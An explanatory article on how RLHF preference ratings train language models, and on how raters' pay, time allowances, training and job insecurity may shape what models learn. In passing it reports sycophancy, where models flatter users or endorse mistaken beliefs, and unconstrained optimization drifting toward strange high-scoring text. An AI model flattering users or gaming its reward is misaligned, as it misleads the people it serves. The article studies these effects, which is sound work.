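# Preference Raters' Working Conditions and the Values That Language Models Learn

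## How preference ratings train a language model

A chatbot's language model first learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing, which gives it knowledge and fluency but no settled way of dealing with people. Later stages of training shape how it answers. In one of them, people read two or more answers to the same request and record which is better. Researchers call these people annotators, labelers or raters, and each recorded judgment is a preference rating. Many raters are contractors whom outside firms, known as vendors, recruit and manage for the developer. Training a model on these ratings is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Researchers disagree about how much the raters' pay, deadlines, instructions and backgrounds affect the finished model, but the way the training works makes such effects possible.

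Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied why raters disagree using MultiPref, a dataset of 10,000 comparisons, each judged by four people. In one comparison, a user asks, "What are some acceptable ways to physically discipline your pet?" One answer states that physical discipline is not an acceptable way to train an animal, and the other starts listing acceptable ways. The raters split. Their choices alone don't show their reasons. Someone who picked the first answer may have cared about animals, worked under guidelines (the written instructions for the job) that put harmlessness first, or been in a hurry and found a refusal easy to approve.

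### From choices to scores

InstructGPT, which OpenAI built in 2022 from its language model GPT-3, is the best-documented early case of the whole procedure. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the vendor Scale AI. The contractors first wrote example answers, which GPT-3 learned to imitate. Then, for each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked four to nine answers from best to worst. A ranking of four answers contains six pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36, so there were roughly ten times as many comparisons as prompts.

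Other developers let raters say how much better one answer is, on a scale of five or eight points. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on RLHF, notes that training usually reduces this rating to a choice between a winner and a loser. The winner may still be a bad answer, since it only has to be better than the other one shown.

The next step is to fit a reward model, which predicts as a number how much raters would like an answer. OpenAI took a language model, removed the final layer that normally predicts the next word, and put in one that outputs a single score. The link between scores and choices is a formula from the statistics of the 1950s, the Bradley-Terry model:

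P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores, and the right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between them. If the scores are equal, there is a 50% chance that a rater prefers A. If A scores 1 point higher, the chance is about 73%, and if it scores 2 points higher, about 88%. Adding ten points to every score would not change these probabilities.

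Training then adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model assigned to the rater's choice. If the reward model scores the refusal in the pet example one point above the list of punishments, the loss is about 0.31 if the rater picked the refusal and about 1.31 if the rater picked the list. In the second case, training pushes the two scores closer together or reverses their order. After training on all the comparisons, the reward model can score answers that no rater has seen.

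The formula can also be used to infer scores from raters' choices. If 73 of 100 raters choose the refusal, the best-fitting scores are one point apart. The gap is the same if all 100 raters favor the refusal but each picks the wrong answer about a quarter of the time, so the scores alone can't distinguish a divided group from a careless one. In practice, the scores can hide even the division. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models scored the two answers in contested pairs about as far apart as in pairs where the raters agreed, even when the training data included every individual vote.

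### From scores to behavior

In the last step, the language model writes answers to a new set of prompts, about 31,000 for InstructGPT. The reward model scores each answer in place of the contractors, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

Left to itself, this process would drift toward strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

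score − β × log(probability under the tuned model / probability under the starting model)

OpenAI set β to 0.02, so an answer that tuning has made a hundred times more likely loses about 0.09 points. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give two reasons for the penalty in *Direct Preference Optimization*: the reward model is accurate only for answers like those it learned from, and without some restraint the language model can end up repeating a few high-scoring ones.

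The penalty is mild. At the theoretical optimum, the tuned model gives each answer its starting probability multiplied by e^(score/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. If raters split 52.5% to 47.5% between two answers, the scores differ by only 0.1. With β at 0.02, the optimum multiplies the odds of the more popular answer against the other by e^5, or about 150. Real training runs stop short of this limit, and OpenAI's also mixed in ordinary text prediction, but a slight preference among raters can still become a strong tendency in the model.

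Direct preference optimization, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains the language model directly on the raters' comparisons, without a separate reward model. It uses the same mathematics to express the score in terms of the language model's own probabilities. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the method still limits how far the model drifts, because it measures those probabilities against the starting model's. The model still learns from the raters' choices, so any bias in them can reach it just as directly.

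This training had a large effect on InstructGPT. Raters preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. According to the *RLHF Book*, Lambert's full textbook, preference training is now one part of a longer process that also includes imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics.

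### What an agreement rate shows

OpenAI checked the quality of the ratings mainly by measuring the agreement rate, which is how often two raters give the same judgment on the same item. The contractors whose ratings trained the model agreed 72.6% of the time. A second group, whose ratings were not used in training, agreed 77.3% of the time. The second group came from the same vendors but had not taken the screening test that OpenAI used to choose the first, so the screening did not lead to higher agreement.

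Ouyang and colleagues considered these figures quite high for such a complex task. Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time, so the contractors were responding to something in common. The reward model learned much of what they shared. It predicted 72.4% of the choices of raters from the groups it had trained on and 69.6% of the choices of raters it had not trained on, which is nearly as well as one contractor's choice predicted another's.

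A raw agreement percentage means little, though, without the rate expected by chance. *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for how models use what they remember about a person, provides an extreme example. Two annotators agreed 97.75% of the time on one question about the test material, but each gave a single answer for almost every item, so the agreement expected by chance was 97.77%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was −0.010. If chance agreement in the InstructGPT comparisons was 50%, a rate of 72.6% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45. Zhang and colleagues report 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, an Nvidia dataset, using a variant of kappa that gives partial credit for ratings that are close but not identical.

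People do not fully agree with themselves either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They favored the same answer in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. The figure was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. The sample is small and the task was different (participants judged answers to their own past questions), but the result suggests that 72.6% agreement between two strangers may not be far below the best raters can do. Some of the inconsistency is hard to explain as a change of mind. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a rater who scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions.

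High agreement among raters does not show that they are right. People who follow the same guidelines against the same deadline may agree because they take the same shortcut. Raters can also disagree without anyone being wrong. Zhang and colleagues sorted the disputed pairs in their two datasets by cause and found that more than 75% of the disagreements involved matters on which reasonable people differ, such as length, complexity or an ambiguous request. Raters may also interpret the criteria differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean comforting, and each can apply that reading so consistently that, as Ghafouri and colleagues note, no test of consistency would detect the difference.

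Whether agreement among raters is desirable depends on what the ratings are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) argues that agreement is a sensible check when raters apply the developer's standard or judge a matter of fact. When they are supposed to represent a population with varied opinions, there is no reason to expect them to agree much. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor label most of the comparisons, so it could not have looked for disagreement in those.

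### What "values" means for a language model

Researchers who study raters can define a language model's "values" without settling whether it has convictions, which is disputed. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), a study by the AI company Anthropic of about 308,000 conversations with its Claude models, counts as a value any normative consideration that appears to influence an answer to a subjective question. It identifies values from what the model writes and makes no claim about the model's inner nature.

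In this sense, a model's values cover what it refuses, whom it agrees with, its tone, how confident it sounds and which considerations it weighs. The pet question is an example of refusal. Agreement becomes sycophancy when a model flatters users or endorses their mistaken beliefs, and Lambert lists sycophancy among the biases that can pass from preference data into the finished model. In the *RLHF Book*'s example of tone, someone is panicking about a presentation. A blunt model tells the person to practice and stop overthinking, while a warmer one first acknowledges that the situation is stressful. In an example from Huang and colleagues, the career advice a student gets depends on whether the model puts more weight on financial security, personal fulfillment or the family's expectations.

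Raters' judgments about how confident an answer should sound can affect how a model answers, and InstructGPT offers a possible example. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that the outcome could not be predicted accurately. In fact, the pumpkin would very likely be obliterated. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model hedged partly because OpenAI had instructed its raters to reward epistemic humility, so they tended to favor cautious answers and the reward model learned this pattern. They did not test this explanation by retraining the model with a different instruction.

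### What goes into a rating

Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the contractors' preferences their model learned from reflected, among other things, the instructions, who gave those instructions, and the fact that this was a paid job. The screen where contractors ranked answers showed a running count of the time. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert lists as open questions whether judgments made at work carry over to the people who use the product, and whether raters follow their instructions or their own values.

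Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rating but is not passed to the reward model. In most datasets, this includes the rater's identity, lapses of judgment and even the day of the week. They proved that standard training combines these influences by ranking each answer by its average chance of being preferred to the others. In their example, a chatbot for college applicants learns from users who mostly come from wealthier families and do not want to read about the Pell Grant, an American subsidy for low-income students. If 80% of users prefer other content, information about the grant ranks below it, however badly the remaining 20% need that information.

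Their remedy is a reward model that estimates a range of possible scores for each answer. A wide range suggests that something unrecorded is influencing the ratings. In one test, the method detected that a dataset had mixed ratings for helpfulness with ratings for harmlessness. But it can miss the effect of a working condition that all raters share, such as a time limit, because that condition can shift all the ratings in one direction without widening the range.

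When a rater ranks the refusal above the list of punishments, that choice reflects the quality of the two answers, the rater's outlook, the instructions and the working conditions. The model is trained only on the choice, so training alone cannot separate these influences.

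## How rating work is paid, timed and taught

Developers publish little about raters' contracts, time limits or written instructions, so most of the evidence comes from journalists, unions and raters willing to talk. The evidence is best for American raters who work on Google's products and much thinner for other developers.

### From the developer to the rater

The vendor that manages a developer's raters may bring in staffing agencies, which employ the raters they supply. Google, for example, gets raters through GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of the Japanese conglomerate Hitachi. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) reports that GlobalLogic took on its first 25 "super raters" for Google's AI products in May 2023 and was hiring up to 20 people a week by that summer. When that was too slow, it turned to agencies. By January 2025 there were about 1,800 super raters. At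 least seven agencies supply GlobalLogic with workers, according to *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 report by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity.

Generalist raters at GlobalLogic start at $16 an hour. Super raters, who usually have a master's degree or a doctorate, earn $20 or more for the same kind of work. Fraizer reports that agency workers took home only about two-thirds of their colleagues' wages. An employee-run survey attached to the Alphabet Workers Union's *GlobalLogic Pay Parity Letter* is only partly consistent with that claim. Super raters earned between $20 and $30, so a gap that large is possible among them, but generalists without a promotion all earned between $16.00 and $19.57, a range too narrow for it. About 70% of promoted workers got no raise with their promotion.

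Google's position is that the raters' employer is responsible for these conditions. *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges* (Eidelson, 2025) quotes a spokesperson who called the raters employees of Hitachi, not of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Google added that it audits its suppliers against a code of conduct. Developers can still influence pay; Anthropic, for example, requires its subcontractors to pay labelers at least $16 an hour, according to an October 2025 Agence France-Presse report carried by CTV News.

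Pressure to work fast can start in the middle of the chain. A rater at Digitive, one of the agencies, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity about a meeting with the man in charge of rating projects for Google. He warned the team members that they would lose their jobs if they didn't get their times down, because the company had not yet won the project.

### When a time allowance acts like a piece rate

Under a piece rate, a worker earns a fixed sum for each finished task. Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan who labels data for five platforms from her home in Medellín, told AFP that she earns between 5 and 25 US cents a task. If she works twice as fast, she earns twice as much an hour. A worker on plain hourly pay earns the same for a day's work at any speed, and is paid for time spent rereading an answer.

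Many American raters have an hourly wage combined with a time allowance, which vendors often call an average estimated time, or AET. Its effect depends on what happens when the time runs out. One worker at Telus, another vendor, described having to check whether YouTube videos broke the rules, with five minutes for a video that might last three hours. If the check took ten minutes, the worker said, Telus paid for five. With an hourly wage w, an allowance A and an actual time t, the pay for a task is then:

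pay = w × (t or A, whichever is smaller)

Raters earn ordinary hourly pay if a task fits within the allowance. If it runs over, they earn w × A however long they take, which is effectively a piece rate. If the vendor credited the full allowance even to raters who finished early, every task would pay a piece rate.

Outlier, a subsidiary of the vendor Scale AI, had a harsher rule on some projects. A former worker said that a task with a one-hour maximum expired when the hour was up, and the worker was paid nothing for it. The figures below compare these rules for a ten-minute task, assuming a wage of $14 an hour and a five-minute limit.

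| Arrangement | Pay for the task | Effective hourly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay for all time worked | $2.33 | $14 |
| Hourly pay up to the allowance | $1.17 | $7 |
| Piece rate of $1.17 | $1.17 | $7 |
| Task expires unpaid at the limit | $0 | $0 |

A time allowance can also put pressure on raters who fear dismissal, even when the vendor pays for every minute. During layoffs, a Digitive contractor called the AET "the almighty driver" because nobody knew what else might save a job. This pressure leaves raters more flexibility than a cap on pay, since a rater judged on average time can spend eight minutes on a hard comparison and make up for it by spending two on an easy one, if there are enough easy ones.

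### What American data workers reported in 2025

AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them for about an hour each. Of the 160, 69% had to meet time allowances, and more than half of that group, or at least 35% of the whole sample, said the allowances were often too short to complete a task accurately. More than 60% skipped tasks or passed them to someone else at least occasionally because the time was too short, and 33% did so every week. Skipping protects a careful rater's record, but it probably also leaves the hardest tasks to people who are willing to rush them.

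Median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 over a full year. Those hours exclude much of the time raters spend waiting for work. Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, 26% spent more than eight, and only 30% said they were paid for that time. At the median wage and hours, eight unpaid hours of waiting a week would lower effective pay from $15 to about $11.76 an hour. Only 22 respondents had ever calculated their effective rate, and 73% of those 22 believed it had fallen below the minimum wage for some period. Waiting is common elsewhere too. The Pulitzer Center describes a South African woman who refines chatbot answers for the vendor Mindrift and starts her days by logging on and hoping for work.

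The report's summary also states that 87% of respondents regularly get tasks for which they lack adequate training. In the detailed answers, 20% said this happened several times a day, 26% several times a week and 37% at least once a month, while 13% said it never happened. The 87% therefore seems to include everyone who did not answer "never". The 46% who faced the problem at least several times a week is a better measure of "regularly".

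These percentages may not be representative of all raters. The researchers piloted the questionnaire with union members and then shared it through social media and worker networks, which probably reached dissatisfied workers more easily than satisfied ones. The union was also campaigning over the conditions the questionnaire covered. Pay is hard to misremember, and the $15 median is close to GlobalLogic's $16 starting wage, but opinions about whether five minutes is long enough depend more on who chose to answer. Many respondents valued remote work and flexible hours, especially those with disabilities or children at home, and wanted to keep their jobs on better terms.

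The mix of jobs is a bigger difficulty for the question of what models learn. Search raters, content writers, moderators and chatbot evaluators from 28 vendors all answered the same questions, and the report does not separate the people who compare model answers from the rest. The video reviewer at Telus was checking content against rules, which is moderation. The report's clearest case of a short time allowance for judging chatbot answers comes from Outlier, where a project with an average time of five minutes included essay-length texts to read, grade and comment on.

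### Guidelines, training and grades

Deadlines this short date back at least to the chatbot boom. Alba (2023), in *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, found that people rating answers from Bard, Gemini's predecessor, earned as little as $14 an hour, had minimal training and sometimes had three minutes to audit an answer. At least some of this work was preference rating, since one contractor at the vendor Appen compared two answers about Florida's ban on gender-affirming care and rated them for helpfulness and relevance.

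Under the guidelines, which Bloomberg obtained, raters were to look for misleading content using what they already knew or a quick web search. The guidance on helpfulness read, "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." In one worked example, an answer to "Who is Michael Jackson?" dated the film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988, and the guidelines classed the error as minor, so a rater who let it pass was following instructions. The instruction is hard to separate from the deadline, because raters cannot check facts rigorously in three minutes, and excusing them from doing so makes three minutes look like enough. Another example concerned evidence for the right dose of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, where relying on a quick search is much riskier.

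Google replied that such ratings "don't directly impact the output of our models" and that some of the worried workers may have been judging tone or presentation, not accuracy. The quoted statement could mean that the ratings had an indirect influence through a reward model, which can be large, or that Google used them only to measure how well Bard was doing. Google also disputed the workers' claim that an automated system flagged them for being slow.

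AWU-CWA and TechEquity report that Google used to encourage raters to skip specialized answers if they lacked "critical expertise", but in late 2024 began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. An evaluator in Arkansas, working for the agency Cynet, caught a model falsely claiming that ginkgo can control tardive dyskinesia, a movement disorder. A rater who had never heard of the condition could have judged little beyond the writing. GlobalLogic did recruit people with advanced degrees, but one biologist with a doctorate said that specialists did the same work as everyone else, apart from a single task.

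Only 15% of the survey's respondents called their training highly effective, and 36% called it not effective. About a quarter were not paid for training time, and 53% were not paid for the tests that qualified them for a project. A rater at WeLocalize, another vendor, said that employers "suggest" training so they don't have to pay for it. An AI fact checker in Florida said instructions were revised three or four times in a row, and guessed that poor instructions caused 75% of all unusable work. Frequent revisions would mean that ratings from different weeks of a project follow different rules.

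Raters often do not know how vendors grade them, either. Only 14% of respondents thought the standards for staying in good standing were completely clear, while 50% found them somewhat unclear and 36% very unclear. Vendors had suspended 31% of respondents at some point, mostly without pay. One GlobalLogic worker in Texas had to reach 97% accuracy using documents that did not cover the range of answers she rated every day. Fraizer reports the same target for the company's content moderators.

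Measuring accuracy requires an approved answer, and many pairs of chatbot answers don't have an obvious one. If GlobalLogic's raters disagreed nearly as often as OpenAI's did for InstructGPT (more than a quarter of the time), few could reach 97% on such comparisons by using their own judgment, and they would have to learn what the checkers liked. How GlobalLogic calculated the figure is not public, and it may have counted only tasks with clear answers. A former Outlier worker similarly said that the company treated subjective projects as objective. According to the worker, when a reviewer with no business background marked down the worker's answer on business, managers advised doing more tasks to raise the average instead of appealing.

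### Dismissals at GlobalLogic

GlobalLogic laid off hundreds of raters in the first months of 2025. Some learned of it on a Monday morning when their logins stopped working. In February the company fired Ricardo Levario, a super rater who had circulated a union survey about pay and conditions. The Alphabet Workers Union filed a federal complaint alleging that GlobalLogic had banned discussion of wages in its online social channels because of him, then used the ban to fire him. In a recording the union shared, a manager tells staff that money and days off are not suitable subjects for those channels.

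A larger round followed in September 2025, when almost 250 GlobalLogic workers lost their jobs after several had complained about pay gaps and asked for better conditions. GlobalLogic declined to comment to AFP, and Google again said that the employer was responsible. Andrew Lauzon, one of those dismissed, had joined the union to campaign for sick leave and health care. He believes the company wanted "docile annotators". The timing makes retaliation plausible for people like Lauzon, but it doesn't explain why the company chose the others.

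These events could also affect the ratings. The company lost people who knew the guidelines, and those who stayed had reason to keep quiet about tasks that made no sense. Fraizer found that GlobalLogic also forbade its content moderators from asking each other too many questions. Raters who cannot discuss their work may judge more independently, which helps in measuring disagreement, but they have fewer chances to correct a misreading of the rules.

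### Higher pay, short projects

By 2026 a much better-paid group of workers had emerged alongside the generalists. Its best-known vendor, Mercor, places tens of thousands of doctors, lawyers and other professionals in part-time contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026). Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) says rates in this market can exceed $150 an hour, and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters advertising $400 an hour for attorneys.

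Advertised rates are a poor guide to what people earn. Mercor pays its contractors more than $2 million a day, according to Bloomberg figures cited by Moneywise, and says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. Divided evenly, that is about $470 a week each, or roughly ten hours' work at $45 an hour. Some earn far more, including a playwright who makes $10,000 a month, according to a Longreads extract from Josh Dzieza's 2026 feature for The Verge. Dzieza writes that such earnings require speed, luck, the right expertise and good scores on productivity measures that the platforms do not explain.

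The same feature, which appeared in Chinese as 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), follows a writer whom Dzieza calls Katya. She had lost her work in content marketing to AI, and Mercor offered her a job after an interview with an AI system. She had to sign a contract, pass a background check and install monitoring software. With several hundred others, she wrote sample requests, ideal answers and detailed lists of what made an answer ideal. She liked the work and the pay, and she had been saving for the deposit on an apartment. Two days after she started, the project paused, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was cancelled.

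Mercor's next offer to Katya came on a Sunday evening, with an introductory meeting 45 minutes after signing. The job was to evaluate conversations between a chatbot and its users, including how well it followed instructions and whether its tone was right. She accepted and worked until she had to sleep. Only this second project was rating work. In the first, she wrote examples and rubrics, which give a model a standard to meet without anyone choosing between two answers.

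Pay in this market can also fall abruptly. Mercor ended Musen, a project for Meta that paid a base rate of $21 an hour and employed about 5,000 people at its peak, and invited workers to join a very similar project called Nova at $16. Futurism's *Short Changed* reports that the company justified the lower rate in emails by promising steadier work and higher limits on weekly hours. A contractor who moved to Nova found the tasks nearly identical, according to VnExpress' *World’s youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*. A Mercor spokesperson called the workers' claims "inaccurate". The Musen workers analyzed videos for Instagram and Facebook, so the episode is evidence about how Mercor treats contractors and only indirectly about preference rating.

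Surveillance is a recurring complaint. Some Mercor contractors told Bloomberg that the monitoring was intrusive and that they felt "treated like cattle". *Why should Big Tech know what you’re working on?* (Euronews, October 2026) reported an accusation that Scale AI had spied on its AI trainers. Vendors have an obvious reason to monitor people who bill by the hour from home, but software that registers activity can make a rater who pauses to think look idle.

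### Labeling harmful content is a different job

In the best-known case of low pay in AI work, the workers identified violent and abusive content rather than rating responses. TIME reported in 2023 that OpenAI's chatbot had depended on these workers, Kenyans who earned less than $2 an hour at Sama, a contractor that also served Meta. *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that Sama is now closing down.

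These workers sorted text into categories, such as violent or sexual, so that software could learn to recognize each kind. They did not choose the better of two answers. If exhaustion or poor pay made their labels less reliable, a filter might let through some abuse or block harmless text, but a reward model would not learn from those mistakes to favor long or confident answers. The case is strong evidence about what parts of the industry have paid and about the harm such material does to people, but it can't show that low pay changed the preferences a chatbot learned.

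The same caution applies to the piece rates of a few cents that AFP found in Colombia and Kenya, which are mostly for labeling images and other data. But some workers do both kinds of job. Google's contractors told Bloomberg that they saw war footage and child sexual abuse material while assessing the quality of products, so a rater may compare two chatbot answers shortly after seeing such material.

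### What confidentiality hides

Raters commonly sign non-disclosure agreements. Fuentes could not tell AFP the name of the company that she said owed her about $900 for three months' work. Experts told Rest of World that outsourcing firms' contracts also often limit what the firms can say about their work for big technology companies, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya* (2025), which summarizes the article. The total number of raters is unknown, but a union organizer estimates that Google may rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten contractors.

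Raters often do not know whom they work for. Katya's managers spoke only of "the client", and the Bard raters did not know where the answers came from or where their feedback went. They cannot tell which model, if any, learned from their ratings. Someone studying a finished chatbot cannot find out how much time its raters had for each task, or what happened to their pay when they ran over. Records of some of this probably exist, since vendors' timers log how long each task takes, but the companies keep them private.

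## The view that working conditions shape what models learn

Some researchers who study data work believe that raters' working conditions affect the model as well as the raters. A person who needs the income, has little time and can lose the job without explanation learns to give whatever answer keeps the job. The rating then records the rater's guess about what the client wants, and training passes that guess on to the model.

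The argument has roots in the nineteenth century, when Marx argued in *Capital Volume One* that pay by output makes workers drive themselves. Because workers on a piece rate have a personal interest in working as hard and as long as possible, the employer can supervise them less and raise the normal pace more easily. He thought piece wages also allow middlemen to keep the difference between what the employer pays and what the worker receives. In one of his examples, which closely resembles a modern time allowance, large tailoring workshops in London called a waistcoat "an hour" and paid sixpence for it. When fashions changed, masters and workers fought over how many hours the new garment was worth.

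A careless preference rating looks exactly like a careful one. Marx assumed that the buyer could judge the work by looking at the product, so that a badly made waistcoat would not earn the full price. The buyer of a rating has to check it against something else, usually an approved answer or other raters' choices, and a worker under pressure has good reason to try to match those instead of rating carefully.

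### Fieldwork in Venezuela and Argentina

*The Data-Production Dispositif* (Miceli and Posada, 2022) gives the fullest account of how this happens. *Dispositif* is the philosopher Michel Foucault's term for a network of rules, practices and objects through which power works. Between 2019 and 2021, Miceli and Posada studied three online platforms operating in Venezuela and an outsourcing company in Buenos Aires that they call Alamo. They collected 210 instruction documents, interviewed 55 workers, managers and clients, and did some of the platforms' tasks themselves.

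The Venezuelan workers depended heavily on the platforms. They earned about $20 a week on average when, by their account, the national minimum wage was about $1 a month. One worker, Olivia, was diabetic and had to pay for her own insulin. The platforms paid out only when a balance reached $5 to $12, and workers who lost their accounts before then lost the money. Juan's platform banned him despite his high accuracy score, and he never found out why. He said that asking questions in the platform's chat channel could also get a worker banned.

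The platforms' algorithms assessed accuracy by giving workers the same item twice to see if the answers matched, comparing answers with ones already on file, and comparing workers with each other. In the last case, the most common answer counted as correct. Workers wrote guides in Spanish to help their colleagues understand the English instructions and stay close to the majority's answers. In one set of instructions, workers were told that the client valued their "individual opinion" and then threatened with a ban if their responses were of low quality.

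In some tasks, this system replaced workers' values with the client's. Gonzalo, who labeled hate speech, said clients would not count a sentence like "kick the latinos out" as hateful, although a Latino would read it differently. If he followed his own reading, the clients would mark his work as wrong.

Miceli and Posada conclude that poverty and dependence make workers obey instructions, including ones that make no sense to them. But the workers at Alamo had a regular salary, equivalent to $1.70 an hour, and those interviewed were satisfied with the job. Most still said that if they were unsure about an instruction, they would go with the client's interpretation, because the client knew what the system was for. Dependence may matter more than the form of pay, since Alamo recruited in poor neighborhoods and preferred to turn away applicants who could find work elsewhere. Or people working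 for a client may generally do what the client asks. Separating these explanations would require a comparison group of workers who could easily afford to lose the job.

Most of the tasks were also quite different from rating chatbot answers. Workers outlined objects in street scenes, photographed identity documents and sorted posts into categories. In the closest task, they chose the better of two lists of search suggestions. The platform that offered it timed the work but, unlike the other two, let workers add comments.

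### From insecure income to compliant ratings

The argument as applied to chatbots is a chain of causes that starts with insecure income, and some links have better evidence than others. Raters who can lose their work overnight pay close attention to whatever determines who stays, which in much of the industry is a count of finished tasks and an accuracy score. *Making Data Work Count* (2023), an ethnographic study of two annotation centers in India, describes counting as a pervasive part of everyday work there.

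Some raters also report pressure to work fast. Varsha Bansal interviewed ten current and former GlobalLogic employees working on Google's AI products for an investigation that the sociologist Antonio Casilli reproduces in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025). One rater's time limit fell from 30 minutes a task to 15, in which she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words each. Rebecca Jackson-Artis said her managers first told her not to worry about time, but two months later a supervisor told her to "just get the numbers done".

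A rater with half the time can still see how long an answer is, how confident it sounds and whether it is neatly laid out, but checking its sources takes longer. Ghafouri and colleagues write that time pressure encourages snap judgments, and they draw on decades of survey research showing that people without an opinion often give one anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. A GlobalLogic super rater said he had to check the accuracy of answers about astrophysics and mathematics despite having "no knowledge" of either subject. Raters who lack time or knowledge plausibly fall back on surface cues, but interviews cannot show how often. Measuring that requires experiments in which researchers vary the time raters have and compare their ratings.

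Pressure to match other raters can then remove the disagreement that might have exposed the problem. One GlobalLogic worker compared two responses at a time, chose the one that fit the guidelines better and rated any violations. When raters disagreed, they met to settle the difference. In practice, she said, "the more domineering of the two bullied the other into changing their answers." Casilli, whom Bansal interviewed, said that such collaboration can improve accuracy but that people with more cultural capital or motivation may sway the group. If bullying settles a dispute, the agreement rate rises even though nobody's judgment has improved.

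This is one worker's description of one vendor, and developers differ. Coyne notes that in its 2022 RLHF work, Anthropic did not select workers by how much they agreed. It banned a few whose work was very poor and otherwise hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for less checking. These raters had less reason to copy each other.

The resulting ratings record compliance, which may be exactly what a developer wants if the raters are following its written guidelines. It is more worrying if they are following something nobody at the developer chose, such as a reviewer's taste, the most common answer or the opinion of the loudest person in a meeting. The model is trained on these ratings as if they were considered preferences. Whether such ratings reached Gemini is unknown, and Google denied a direct effect to Bansal, much as it had about Bard.

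### The rater state hypothesis

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose another way that working conditions affect model behavior. In their account, strain changes what raters actually prefer, even if nobody is pressing them to comply.

The paper defines a rater's state as the person's current emotions, attention and self-control under the conditions of the work. A *rater state shift* is a systematic and sustained change in that state. It becomes a *rater state confound* when a recorded preference reflects that state rather than a stable judgment of the answers. If many raters share the same conditions, their confounds may be correlated, which the paper calls *correlated rater state bias*. For example, if strained raters produce a fifth of the ratings and are 15 percentage points more likely than others to choose a comforting answer, overall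 support for that answer rises by three points. Collecting more ratings under the same conditions will not remove this increase.

Workers might carry the strain over from other tasks, for example if they label violent content in the morning and compare chatbot answers in the afternoon. The comparisons themselves might also be distressing if they involve self-harm or abuse. Carryover should appear in the records as a delayed effect of a rater's earlier assignments, while direct exposure should make choices drift within a session as disturbing prompts become more frequent.

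Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that distressed raters come to favor answers that acknowledge feelings at once, validate the user without conditions, and delay giving advice. They call this pattern "survival level emotional authenticity". Their reasoning comes partly from attachment theory in psychology, according to which distress makes people seek closeness and safety. They make five predictions:

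1. The longer raters have been exposed to disturbing content, the more they prefer unconditional validation.
2. The resulting model shows the pattern most strongly when users write about trauma or loneliness, and least when they ask neutral factual questions.
3. Models whose raters came from different populations and worked under different conditions differ most on emotional prompts and are most alike on neutral ones.
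4. When a user is in distress, an affected model offers much more validation relative to advice and referrals than a model trained under standard conditions.
5. When a prompt falls between a need for support and a reason to refuse, as when someone expresses suicidal thoughts, an affected model leans toward supportive engagement over a formulaic refusal.

Only the first prediction is about the raters, and testing it would require vendors' private records. The others are about finished models, so outsiders can look for the predicted behavior. However, testing the third, fourth and fifth as stated also requires knowing how the raters worked. The proposed audit would use 200 prompts, 50 each on trauma, loneliness, neutral information and ambiguous safety cases. Each model would answer every prompt at least five times. Software would then measure features such as how early the first validating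 statement appears and the ratio of validating statements to pieces of advice.

A planned pilot would test whether these measures work by applying them to three successive versions of Tülu 3 8B, an openly available model: one trained on example answers, one further trained by direct preference optimization, and one finally trained on tasks with checkable results. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated the newly generated comparisons used in the second stage, so the pilot could detect a comforting style that passed from one model to another with no human rater involved, but it could not show that human strain caused the style.

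The paper rightly presents this as a hypothesis. It acknowledges that most of the evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labeling, with little direct evidence from preference rating. It also reports no public evidence that strain from one kind of work carried over to the other in the same people.

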